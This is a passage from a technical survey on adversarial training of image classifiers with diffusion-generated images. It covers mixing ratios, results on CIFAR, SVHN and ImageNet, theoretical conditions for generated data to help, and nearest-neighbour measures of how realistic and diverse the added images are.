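α · E over original (x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
+ (1 − α) · E over generated x [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, c(x)) ]

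Here c(x) is the pseudo-label, and α is the original share, the proportion of each batch that comes from the original data. At α = 1 this is plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the network trains only on generated images. A larger α makes each batch more realistic but repeats the same original images more often. The attack is the same for original and generated images. The CIFAR-10 experiments used the TRADES loss, ten attack steps and weight averaging.

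### How often the network sees each image

The standard CIFAR-10 run lasted 400 epochs. With generated data, an epoch means 50,000 images drawn from the mixture, regardless of the size of the generated pool. At a batch size of 1,024, the run takes about 19,500 steps and processes 20 million images.

With a million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, set α to 0.3. The 20 million presentations then divide as follows:

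- Originals: 0.3 × 20 million = 6 million presentations of 50,000 images, or 120 for each.
- Generated images: 0.7 × 20 million = 14 million presentations of a million images, or 14 for each.

Without the generated images, each original image would appear 400 times. Adversarial training takes the same amount of compute in both cases, but training the generator and drawing the samples require extra compute.

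### Results by dataset

The table shows the main results of Gowal and colleagues. The generated pool held five million images for ImageNet and one million for the other datasets. The CIFAR results were records in 2021 for training without external data, but newer work has passed them.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Network | Robust accuracy without generated images | Robust accuracy with them | Change in clean accuracy |
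|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | +1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 78.31% | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | −0.40 |
| SVHN, l∞, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | +1.28 |
| TinyImageNet, l∞, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | +9.39 |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | ResNet-152 | 44.44% | 45.30% | +0.04 |

The first three baselines are the group's own records from 2020, which used a somewhat different training recipe, so some of those gains may not come from the generated images. A closer comparison on CIFAR-10 uses WRN-28-10 and the same recipe with and without generated images. The network averaged 54.44% when trained on the original images alone and reached 60.73% with a million generated images added.

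With 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, just above the 65.87% that the same architecture reached in 2020 with half a million external photographs. The small ResNet-18 reached 58.50% in this setting, more than the far larger WRN-70-16 did when trained on the original images alone. Generated images were still less useful per image than photographs, since a million of them gave less robustness than half a million photographs. The 100-million run scored 2.5 points higher than the one-million run, but it also trained five times as long, so the gain can't be credited to the larger pool alone. The 100-million run's clean accuracy was 88.74%, below the 91.10% of the network trained with photographs.

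A network can have high measured robust accuracy without being robust if its gradients are useless to the attacker. AutoAttack checks for this with a final attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. That attack did not succeed on any image that had withstood the earlier attacks, so useless gradients are unlikely to explain the high accuracy.

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The generator used for the TinyImageNet result was trained on the full ImageNet, so its training data included photographs that were not in the classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues later measured the effect of these extra photographs, using a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% when they trained the diffusion model on TinyImageNet alone, and to 31.30% with a version trained on ImageNet. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore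 came from the extra real photographs used to train the generator.

On ImageNet, the gain from adding generated images was under one point after 200 epochs. It was larger after 100 epochs (42.31% with generated images and 40.04% without), but the network without them improved by 4.4 points over another 100 epochs on the original images and nearly caught up. ImageNet already has well over a million training images, so a shortage of data should hurt less there than on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues point to network size instead, because the smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from generated images (42.57% to 42.75%). Both explanations fit the few runs they made.

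### Generated images alone, and with other augmentations

With α at zero, the robust network trains on no original photographs. A WRN-28-10 trained this way on a million DDPM images reached 58.43% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, four points more than with the originals alone. The originals still influenced the network through the generator and the pseudo-labels, and putting them back into the batches raised the result to the 60.73% above. The generator has to be good, however, as images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, gave only 43.34% in the same experiment.

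Cropping and patching apply to generated images as easily as to real ones. In a March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with a million DDPM images. On WRN-70-16, robust accuracy was 60.07% with CutMix alone, 63.58% with the generated images alone, and 64.20% with both, a record at the time for training without external data. CutMix improved accuracy by only 0.6 points when used with the generated images, compared with about three points on the original data alone.

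On a smaller network even that remainder disappears. A WRN-28-10 trained on the DDPM images scored 60.73% with CutMix and 60.73% without it, though the run with CutMix lasted twice as long. Wang and colleagues then compared six augmentations on the same architecture, with a million images from the newer diffusion model:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 91.12% | 63.35% |
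| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

Five runs of the setup in the first row had a spread of 0.12 points, so Cutout and IDBH perform about as well as it does, and CutMix performs slightly worse. Without generated data, IDBH was the best of these methods. Generated images seem to provide most of the benefit of the hand-designed transformations.

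### A newer diffusion model

Diffusion models improved quickly after DDPM came out in 2020. Wang and colleagues kept nearly the whole training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM (elucidating diffusion model), published in 2022. People can't tell the two models' images apart by eye, but EDM has a better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images lie from real ones in the feature space of an image-recognition network. Lower is better, and the unconditional EDM scored 1.97 compared with DDPM's 3.17.

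They also used a class-conditional version, which takes the desired class as an input, so the second step of the procedure no longer needs a classifier to label the images. They still used a classifier, an ordinary WRN-28-10, to select images for the sets of a million CIFAR images. They generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that it scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

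The fairest comparison of the two generators is between the longest runs. Both used WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs and a batch size of 1,024.

| Generator | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| EDM, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The EDM network scored more than four points higher than the DDPM network on both clean and robust accuracy, with half as many generated images. It was the first adversarially trained network to pass 90% clean and 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data, and it also beat every listed network that had used such data. With a million images and 400 epochs, the same architecture reached 65.54% robust accuracy with EDM and 63.58% with DDPM, so the gap was only about two points in the shorter run. Some of the gain came from small changes to the training recipe. In a separate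 test, label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, accounted for about half a point.

A better generator also reduces the number of images and training epochs needed. A WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, while reaching 63.38% with DDPM had taken 100 million images and 2,000 epochs.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy without external data from 34.64% to 42.67%, again with WRN-70-16 and 50 million generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 63.56% to 75.22%. Robust accuracy reached 84.86% on CIFAR-10 under the l2 budget and 64.01% on SVHN with a WRN-28-10. These robust accuracies were all records in 2023.

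### How many images, and how good

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images but always trained for 400 epochs. The last column below is calculated from the exposure arithmetic, using a 0.3 share of original images.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Average appearances of each generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | – |
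| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 280 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 28 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 14 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 2.8 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.28 |

The network lost nine points between its best checkpoint and the end of training when no generated images were used, but adding 500,000 eliminated this drop. Going from one million generated images to 50 million added only about one point.

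Wang and colleagues explain this plateau by the network's limited capacity to use so much data. The length of the run must also play a part. A 400-epoch run shows the network only about 14 million generated images, so most of a 50-million pool never appears in it. When they trained the same architecture for longer on 20 million images, with larger batches and α = 0.2, robust accuracy at the end of training kept rising:

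- 400 epochs: 63.84%
- 800 epochs: 65.63%
- 1,200 epochs: 66.60%
- 1,600 epochs: 67.10%
- 2,400 epochs: 67.30%

With generated images, the network evidently still had capacity left after 400 epochs, though the last 800 epochs barely improved the results. Without them, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's score from 54.57% to 53.13%.

A network can apparently train on the same photographs hundreds of times without robust overfitting, provided they make up only a small part of each batch. In the 2,400-epoch run, each original photograph appeared about 480 times, and robust accuracy never fell. In the run without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after 86 passes and then fell by almost ten points.

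Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the images by changing the number of denoising steps. They generated a million images at each setting, with and without class conditioning, and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set.

| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
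| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, lower FID went with higher robust accuracy, and both were best at 20 steps. Robust accuracy rose most between five and ten steps, then varied by about half a point. Even the crude five-step images raised it by about three points compared with using no generated images.

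Class-conditional images generated in ten steps gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional images generated in 20 (62.81% against 62.45%), even though their FID was worse (2.48 against 1.96). The labels are a likely reason, since a class-conditional image is labelled with the class it was generated for and an unconditional image with a classifier's guess, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the images themselves.

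### Using the diffusion model's internal features

In all these experiments the diffusion model produces pictures and has no further role. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what it computes along the way. To remove noise from an image, a diffusion model has to form an internal description of the image's content, and this description changes little under small perturbations. Their method, Diffusion Representation Alignment, adds a step to adversarial training:

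1. Add a small, fixed amount of noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and record the activations of an intermediate layer.
2. Attack the image as usual, and record the classifier's own internal representation of the attacked version.
3. Pass the classifier's representation through a small extra network that translates it into the diffusion model's feature space.
4. Add a penalty to the loss that falls as the two representations become more similar in direction.

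The full loss is the adversarial training loss minus λ times the cosine similarity of the two representations, with λ = 1.2. The classifier doesn't use the diffusion model or the extra network after training, so it runs as fast as before.

Huang and colleagues tested adversarial training with and without generated images, following the recipe of Wang and colleagues. The l∞ perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

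| Dataset and network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | Robust accuracy with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 36.52% | 37.43% |
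| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Alignment improved robust accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.4 points without generated images and less than one point with them. It also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 4.6 points for the WRN-34-10 trained without generated images and by 0.7 to 1.2 points for the other networks.

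In the ImageNet rows, generated images alone added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 3.3 points to ViT-B/16, compared with less than one point in Gowal and colleagues' 2021 result. The generator was newer and the networks were different. These networks started from DINOv3, a family of models already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, so the results depend partly on outside data. They still show that generated images can help on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

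The benefit didn't always extend to other kinds of attack. Huang and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks against l2 attacks with a budget of 2.0, which the networks had not been trained on. For ViT-B/16, adding generated images lowered robust accuracy from 53.26% to 50.75%, and adding alignment then raised it to 55.81%. For ConvNeXt-B, both additions improved robust accuracy.

In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as an alignment target. They trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then aligned a WRN-28-10 with it. Robust accuracy fell from 63.35% without alignment to 62.62%. The useful features therefore come from learning to generate images, not just from exposure to noise.

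They also counted how many principal components a CIFAR-10 classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. These components are the directions in which the network's internal representations vary most. A classifier trained with plain adversarial training needed 14. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, while adding alignment alone raised it to 42. The two uses of the diffusion model change the classifier in opposite ways, which may be why their gains add up. The number might drop to 11 because generated images are easier to classify than real ones, as earlier evidence suggests. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works, although Wang and colleagues had found that robustness rises as FID falls.

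### The leaders on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that researchers use to compare robust networks. It scores each network with AutoAttack and replaces the score when someone finds a stronger attack. To keep the scores reliable, it admits only networks that always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimisation while classifying. This excludes defences that use a diffusion model to clean each input at test time. The scores can be well below those first published. For example, the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with external photographs scored 62.5% in 2019 but scores 59.53% on RobustBench.

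The top five CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench's list of downloadable models, as it stood in early 2025, all date from 2023 and 2024:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16, Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
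| 5 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |

At least four of the five networks were trained with diffusion-generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the recipe of Wang and colleagues for both of their networks. Peng and colleagues used 50 million generated images, as Wang and colleagues had, but changed the architecture. MeanSparse modifies a trained network, so it adds no training data. The network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on external photographs with CutMix ranks eleventh, just ahead of the one that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million DDPM images. Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% in 2026, also with 50 million generated images, which would rank third in this list.

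## Conditions under which added examples help

Better generators have produced more robust networks. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues tested whether images that don't look real can also help. For each CIFAR-10 class, they compressed the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each and fitted a Gaussian distribution to those numbers. To make a new image, they drew 200 numbers from the Gaussian of one class and reversed the compression. The images are extremely blurry, with an FID of about 118, compared with about 3 for DDPM.

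They made a million such images and trained a WRN-28-10 on various mixtures of them with the originals. When originals made up 80% of the mixture, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small but more than twice the spread between repeated runs. Robust accuracy improved at every share of originals from 50% to 90%, but fell when originals made up less than half the mixture.

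Realism therefore can't be strictly necessary. Gowal and colleagues argue that crops and blends are diverse if the training set is, but lack complementarity, meaning they mostly repeat the training set instead of supplying what it lacks. The Gaussian samples look unrealistic, but they don't copy the training images.

### Four conditions

Gowal and colleagues then asked when a network trained only on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution of images with correct labels. Let X be the set of realistic images, f*(x) the correct label of x, and c(x) its pseudo-label. For any set of images W, let P(W) be the probability that a real image falls in W, and Q(W) the probability that a generated one does. As before, S is the set of allowed perturbations. They state four conditions:

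1. Accurate labeller: c(x) = f*(x) for every x in X.
2. Matching distribution: Q(W) = P(W) for every measurable part W of X.
3. No adversarial samples: Q(W) = 0 for the set W of all points x + δ, with x in X and δ in S, where c(x + δ) ≠ c(x). In words, the generator never lands on a slightly altered realistic image that fools the labeller.
4. Coverage: Q(W) > 0 for every open part W of X, so every kind of realistic image turns up sometimes, however rarely.

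They also assume that two realistic images within the perturbation budget of each other always have the same label. In an earlier preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues gave only three conditions, leaving out the matching distribution, under the heading "Randomness is Enough". They later used the more cautious heading "Randomness might be enough".

### Limited and unlimited capacity

Two propositions combine these conditions. For a network of limited capacity, an accurate labeller and a matching distribution are enough. If the generator produces each image with its real-world probability and the labeller is always right, the two training objectives are identical and so are their solutions. Real generators only come close to this, so Gowal and colleagues cite a known bound on the error under attack. The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has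 to move to turn one distribution into the other. As the generator improves, this distance shrinks and robust accuracy should approach the ideal.

For a network of unlimited capacity, the distribution no longer has to match. An accurate labeller, no adversarial samples and coverage are enough, by an argument in two steps:

- No generated image near a realistic one has a conflicting label, so an unlimited network can bring its error under attack on the generated images down to zero.
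- If an attacker could still fool the network in some region of realistic images, the generator would sometimes produce images from that region, and the error on generated images would be above zero. Zero error on generated images therefore means zero error on real ones.

Gowal and colleagues explain the Gaussian result by considering a network with unlimited capacity. Such a network can fit both the blurry images and the realistic ones, so the blurry images do no harm. How often realistic images appear doesn't matter, because even an error with a weight of one in a million keeps the average error above zero.

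The first step needs more than the conditions provide. An attacker can move each of two images by ε, so images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart for any network to classify both correctly under attack. The conditions only rule out conflicts within ε of a realistic image, and they don't cover conflicts between two unrealistic images. The second proposition is therefore better treated as a guide to what matters than as a guarantee.

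The Gaussian samples also fail the coverage condition if taken literally. Apart from a final clipping of pixel values, all samples of a class lie in a 200-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and photographs with fine detail lie outside it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They are also sufficient for matching a network trained on the true distribution, which is much harder than beating one trained on 50,000 photographs.

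### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Gowal and colleagues tested how much the labeller's accuracy matters by replacing their usual labeller with less accurate ones. Robust accuracy fell as the labeller got worse, but by much less than the labeller's accuracy did. With a million DDPM images, replacing the usual 95.68% accurate labeller with one that was 74.47% accurate lowered robust accuracy from 60.73% to 58.15% for a WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 59.83% for a WRN-70-16. Both results were still well above those without generated images.

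To test training data that matched the true distribution, the researchers needed a distribution they could sample at will, which photographs don't offer. They therefore used BigGAN's output as the true distribution. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian blurs and tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. As the share of blurs fell, robust accuracy rose and the differences between small and large networks shrank. Once the training distribution matched the test distribution, networks of every size made almost no errors under attack.

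That last result is weak evidence about photographs, because BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify. The WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. With DDPM images, the corresponding gap was under six points.

In the coverage test, blurs made up 99% of the training data, and the other 1% was BigGAN images from a growing number of classes, from none to all ten. Large networks gained much more than small ones as classes were added. With all ten present, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than ResNet-18, although both had trained on the same blurs. Large networks can evidently learn much more from rare realistic examples than small ones can. However, adding whole classes is a coarse way to vary coverage, because a real generator is more likely to miss unusual poses or backgrounds within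 a class.

Gowal and colleagues didn't test adversarial samples separately. They argue that such a sample has the same effect as a labelling error, since both pair a realistic image with a wrong label. They also think such samples would be rare. Even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of tries to find an adversarial example, so a generator that isn't designed to find one is unlikely to produce it by chance.

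### Realism against complementarity

Realism matters most when a network's capacity is limited. Suppose, for example, that realistic images fall into two groups, A and B, that the generator also produces unrealistic images, and that the network learns the most frequent groups first until its capacity runs out.

| Group | Real images | Generated images | Half original, half generated |
|---|---|---|---|
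| A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Junk | 0% | 50% | 25% |

When trained only on generated images, a network with capacity for one group learns the junk and is useless on real images. A network with capacity for two groups learns the junk and group A, and gets 90% of real images right. A network with capacity for all three gets everything right despite the junk. If the generator never produced group B, extra capacity would not help, because the network would have no examples of that group to learn from. Realism is therefore critical for the small network, but the large one can be accurate despite the junk if the generated images include both A and B.

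The last column shows the effect of the original share α. Mixing in originals makes A the most frequent group, so even the smallest network gets 90% of real images right. A larger α also reduces the number of wrong labels, since only the generated images have pseudo-labels. If a quarter of the pseudo-labels are wrong, 17.5% of all training labels are wrong at α = 0.3, compared with 5% at α = 0.8.

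The example leaves out a drawback, less complementarity, so the best share of generated images depends on how good the generator is. The Gaussian blurs worked best when they made up a fifth of each batch, whereas training on DDPM images alone beat training on the originals. With the best share for each generator, DDPM images added 6.29 points and images from the StyleGAN2 generator added 3.73. BigGAN and a variational autoencoder, which decodes random codes into images, added between one and two points each, hardly more than the blurs.

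### Label cost and generator cost

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) studies linear and logistic regression under l2 attacks, a setting simple enough for exact calculations. The training data are n₁ real labelled examples and n₂ generated ones, which get pseudo-labels from a model trained without attacks. The main theorem concerns the final model's excess risk, the amount by which its loss under attack exceeds the lowest possible loss. It splits this risk into a term due to the pseudo-labels, a term due to the generator, and the product of the two.

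The label cost comes from errors in the pseudo-labels. In linear regression without attacks, the loss on one example is

(xᵀθ − xᵀθ₀ − noise)²

where θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the model behind the labels. The two have symmetrical roles, so any error in the labeller passes in full to the new model. Labelling a pool once with a fixed model therefore can't improve ordinary training. An attack breaks the symmetry:

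((x + δ)ᵀθ − xᵀθ₀ − noise)²

The perturbation δ multiplies only θ, and the loss becomes more sensitive to θ than to θ₀. As the attack gets stronger, labelling errors matter less compared with the error of adversarial training on the real examples alone. This is consistent with the 74.47% labeller still giving large gains.

Unlabelled inputs are also more informative when there is an attacker. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the best robust model is

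θ_ε = (I + kΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀

where k is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. A learner has to estimate Σ as well as θ₀, and it doesn't need labels for that. Without an attack the best model is θ₀ itself, and knowing Σ more precisely helps much less.

Samples from a generator trained on the same examples as the classifier can help even though they add no new information. Xing and colleagues point out that a generator can carry assumptions about the inputs that plain adversarial training has no way to use. Their example is a covariance matrix Σ whose entries are tiny except near the diagonal. An estimator that uses this structure gets much closer to the true Σ from the same data, and samples drawn from its estimate improve the classifier.

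The generator cost measures how far the generated inputs are from real ones. If each generated example has weight w in the loss, this cost is roughly

[ b²(wn₂)² + v₁n₁ + v₂w²n₂ ] / (n₁ + wn₂)²

Here b is the bias caused by the mismatch between the generator's distribution and the real one, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the loss gradient on real and generated data. At full weight (w = 1), adding a few samples from a poor generator can lower the error by reducing the variance, but adding many will raise it because the added bias outweighs that reduction.

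Tuning the weight changes this conclusion. If n₂ doubles and w halves, wn₂ keeps the same value m. The bias term and the denominator don't change, while the last variance term, v₂m²/n₂, falls by half. With the best weight, a larger pool is therefore always better under attack, even if it comes from a poor generator. The weight is another way to express the original share. At α = 0.8, the million Gaussian blurs count as much as 12,500 originals, so w is 0.0125.

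Xing and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, with 1,000 labelled images. Half of the added images showed other aeroplanes and cars, and half came from the remaining eight classes, so an image of a frog could be labelled as a car. They compared full weight with an algorithm that sets the weight w early in training, using the difference in loss between the original and added images.

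| Added images | Robust accuracy, w = 1 | Robust accuracy, adjusted w |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.7% |

These are averages over ten runs. At full weight, 2,000 added images seem to do worse than 200, but the standard error there is 1.7 points, so the dip may be chance. Adjusting the weight clearly helped with 4,000 images or more, and it did as well as the best fixed weight found by search.

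The theorems cover linear models, whose capacity is fixed. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing extends the analysis to two-layer networks, which are still much simpler than a WideResNet, and finds that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on large weights.

### Unlabelled images from another source

The proof by Carmon and colleagues assumes that the useful part of the unlabelled pool comes from the same distribution as the labelled examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) makes a similar assumption and proves that one labelled example is sufficient if the pool is large enough. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a pool drawn from a different distribution. Its data model passes Gaussian noise through a nonlinear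 function, as many image generators do.

Each class has a centre, the average position of its examples in the classifier's feature space. Call the original centres μ₁ and μ₂ and those of the pool m₁ and m₂. Deng and colleagues measure the shift between the two sources as

shift = max(‖m₁ − μ₁‖, ‖m₂ − μ₂‖) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

If the pool's shift from the original source is below a constant that is at most 1/4, a fixed number of labelled examples and a pool of about ε²√d log d examples are enough to bring robust error below 1%. The pool would need to be nearly as large even if it came from the original source. Once the shift reaches 1/2, the worst possible pool gives a robust error of at least 49%, about the same as guessing. Such a pool might lie so far to one side that the boundary learned from it leaves both original classes on the same side. The proofs don't cover shifts between these two thresholds.

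A shifted pool can also be as good as one from the original source, or better. In their example, the pool's centres lie in the same directions as the originals but half as far out. They prove that this pool gives at least as much robustness as the same number of examples from the original source, and in simulations it gave more. They suggest that the shifted data act as a form of regularisation. By the formula above, this pool has a shift of exactly 1/2, at which the worst pool is already useless, so whether a pool helps depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

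Even a distant pool can help if it depends on the same features. For example, eyes and ears distinguish both dog breeds and cat breeds, though in different ways. If only m of the d features matter in both sources, a learner can use the pool to find those features, then train on the labelled data with the others removed. The number of labelled examples required grows with √m instead of √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

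As a practical test, Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 images within hours by searching Bing for keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the keywords on only 68% of the images. Adding them with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy to 58.8% under a 40-step PGD attack. The gain was about half of what Carmon and colleagues achieved with carefully filtered images, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differed. On SVHN, Deng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the extra house numbers. The noisy images helped at all four noise levels, but less as the noise increased.

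*Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, training against the worst-case distribution close to the observed data. Its guarantees require that the classes form separate clusters and that the unlabeled data differ at most slightly from the original source.

### Regions the generator misses

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) presents a newer theory for generators that miss part of the real distribution. It considers only clean accuracy, but its results are still relevant to the coverage condition. It uses "adversarial classifier" to mean a network that does well on synthetic data and badly on real data, which has nothing to do with perturbed inputs.

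Training on generated data works about as well as theory predicts for real data if the generator gives some probability to every region where real images occur, and no region is too much more likely under the real distribution than under the generator. If the generator misses a region, a sufficiently flexible network can be almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong in that region, and training on more generated data won't expose the error. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions is tiny, because the missed images can be very close to generated ones. The bound that Gowal and colleagues cite for networks of limited capacity therefore can't extend to arbitrarily flexible networks, so it makes sense that they switch from requiring a matching distribution to requiring coverage.

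Odunlami and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting how fast the network's output, and the true label probabilities, can change between nearby images. The excess error is then at most the probability that a real image lies beyond the reach of the correctly classified generated ones. Adversarial training also limits how the output changes near each example, so it may similarly extend the reach of generated images, but the theorem doesn't establish this. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a bound on ordinary error that improves when generated samples are close to real ones and the model is stable around both.

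Odunlami and colleagues used four recent image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. Another network could tell the copies from the photographs almost perfectly, which suggests that the generators miss most of the real distribution in the strict sense. By training on deliberately mislabeled photographs, they also built a classifier with 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% error on real ones. Ordinary training did not produce such a gap. Across 90 network designs trained only on generated images, those with lower error on generated images usually had lower error on real ones too. Strict coverage may therefore be rare in practice, but generated images are still useful, and the theory doesn't explain why.

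### What poor samples do

The theories differ most on clearly unrealistic samples. Gowal and colleagues argue that these samples waste network capacity, so a large enough network can tolerate them as long as realistic images also appear. Xing and colleagues argue that they add a bias that more samples can't remove, and that the remedy is to give them less weight. Deng and colleagues prove that a pool of added samples with a badly shifted distribution can ruin a classifier completely.

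Part of the disagreement comes from differences in setup. In their proofs, Deng and colleagues use the labelled examples only to label the pool, then train the final classifier on the pool alone. The original share is therefore zero, and nothing can correct a bad pool. In their image experiments, half of each batch was original, and even noisy images helped. The linear models of Xing and colleagues can't learn one rule for realistic inputs and another for unrealistic ones, so they can't avoid bias. The coverage experiment with 99% blurs suggests that a deep network can learn separate rules to some extent.

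All three accounts are compatible with the Gaussian experiment, in which a few blurs helped and a majority hurt, but they differ on how a larger network should respond to the same blurs. If capacity is the problem, a larger network should tolerate a larger share of them, whereas a fixed bias would hurt it just as much. Gowal and colleagues compared network sizes only on BigGAN's easy images and ran the test on real photographs with only one network, a WRN-28-10, so their results don't settle whether a larger network would tolerate more blurs when trained on photographs.

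## Measuring realism and diversity

Conditions such as coverage concern everything a generator could produce, but researchers have only samples of its output. To compare generators, they need metrics they can calculate from a few thousand images. A useful metric should also predict which added images will raise robust accuracy, and researchers can check several metrics against the experiments from 2021.

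### Where the nearest neighbour lies

One test looks for each added image's closest neighbour. In their March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues ran it in four steps:

1. Take 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the 10,000 test images and 10,000 added images.
2. Pass them all through an image network and record its internal activations, because distances between raw pixel values reveal little about content.
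3. Compress each image's activations to 100 numbers, using the directions in which the original images vary most.
4. For each added image, find the closest of the other 29,999 images and note which set it belongs to.

The activations came from LPIPS, a network-based measure of how similar two images look. If the added images were new samples from the same distribution as CIFAR-10, each of the three sets would contain an added image's closest neighbour about a third of the time. If the closest neighbour is in the training set much more often than that, the added images are close to copies. If it is much more often another added image, the added images are either far from all real ones or very similar to each other, and the test can't distinguish between these two cases.

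| Added images | Neighbour in added set | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images | 40.68% | 30.12% | 29.20% | 1.09 |
| MixUp | 3.75% | 95.93% | 0.32% | 0.18 |
| Cutout | 5.63% | 94.15% | 0.22% | 0.23 |
| CutMix | 11.51% | 84.04% | 4.45% | 0.53 |
| Gaussian blurs | 98.55% | 0.73% | 0.72% | 0.09 |
| VDVAE (the variational autoencoder) | 87.53% | 6.71% | 5.76% | 0.46 |
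| BigGAN | 77.96% | 11.53% | 10.51% | 0.68 |
| DDPM | 58.05% | 21.79% | 20.16% | 0.97 |

The last column condenses the three shares p into one number, their entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

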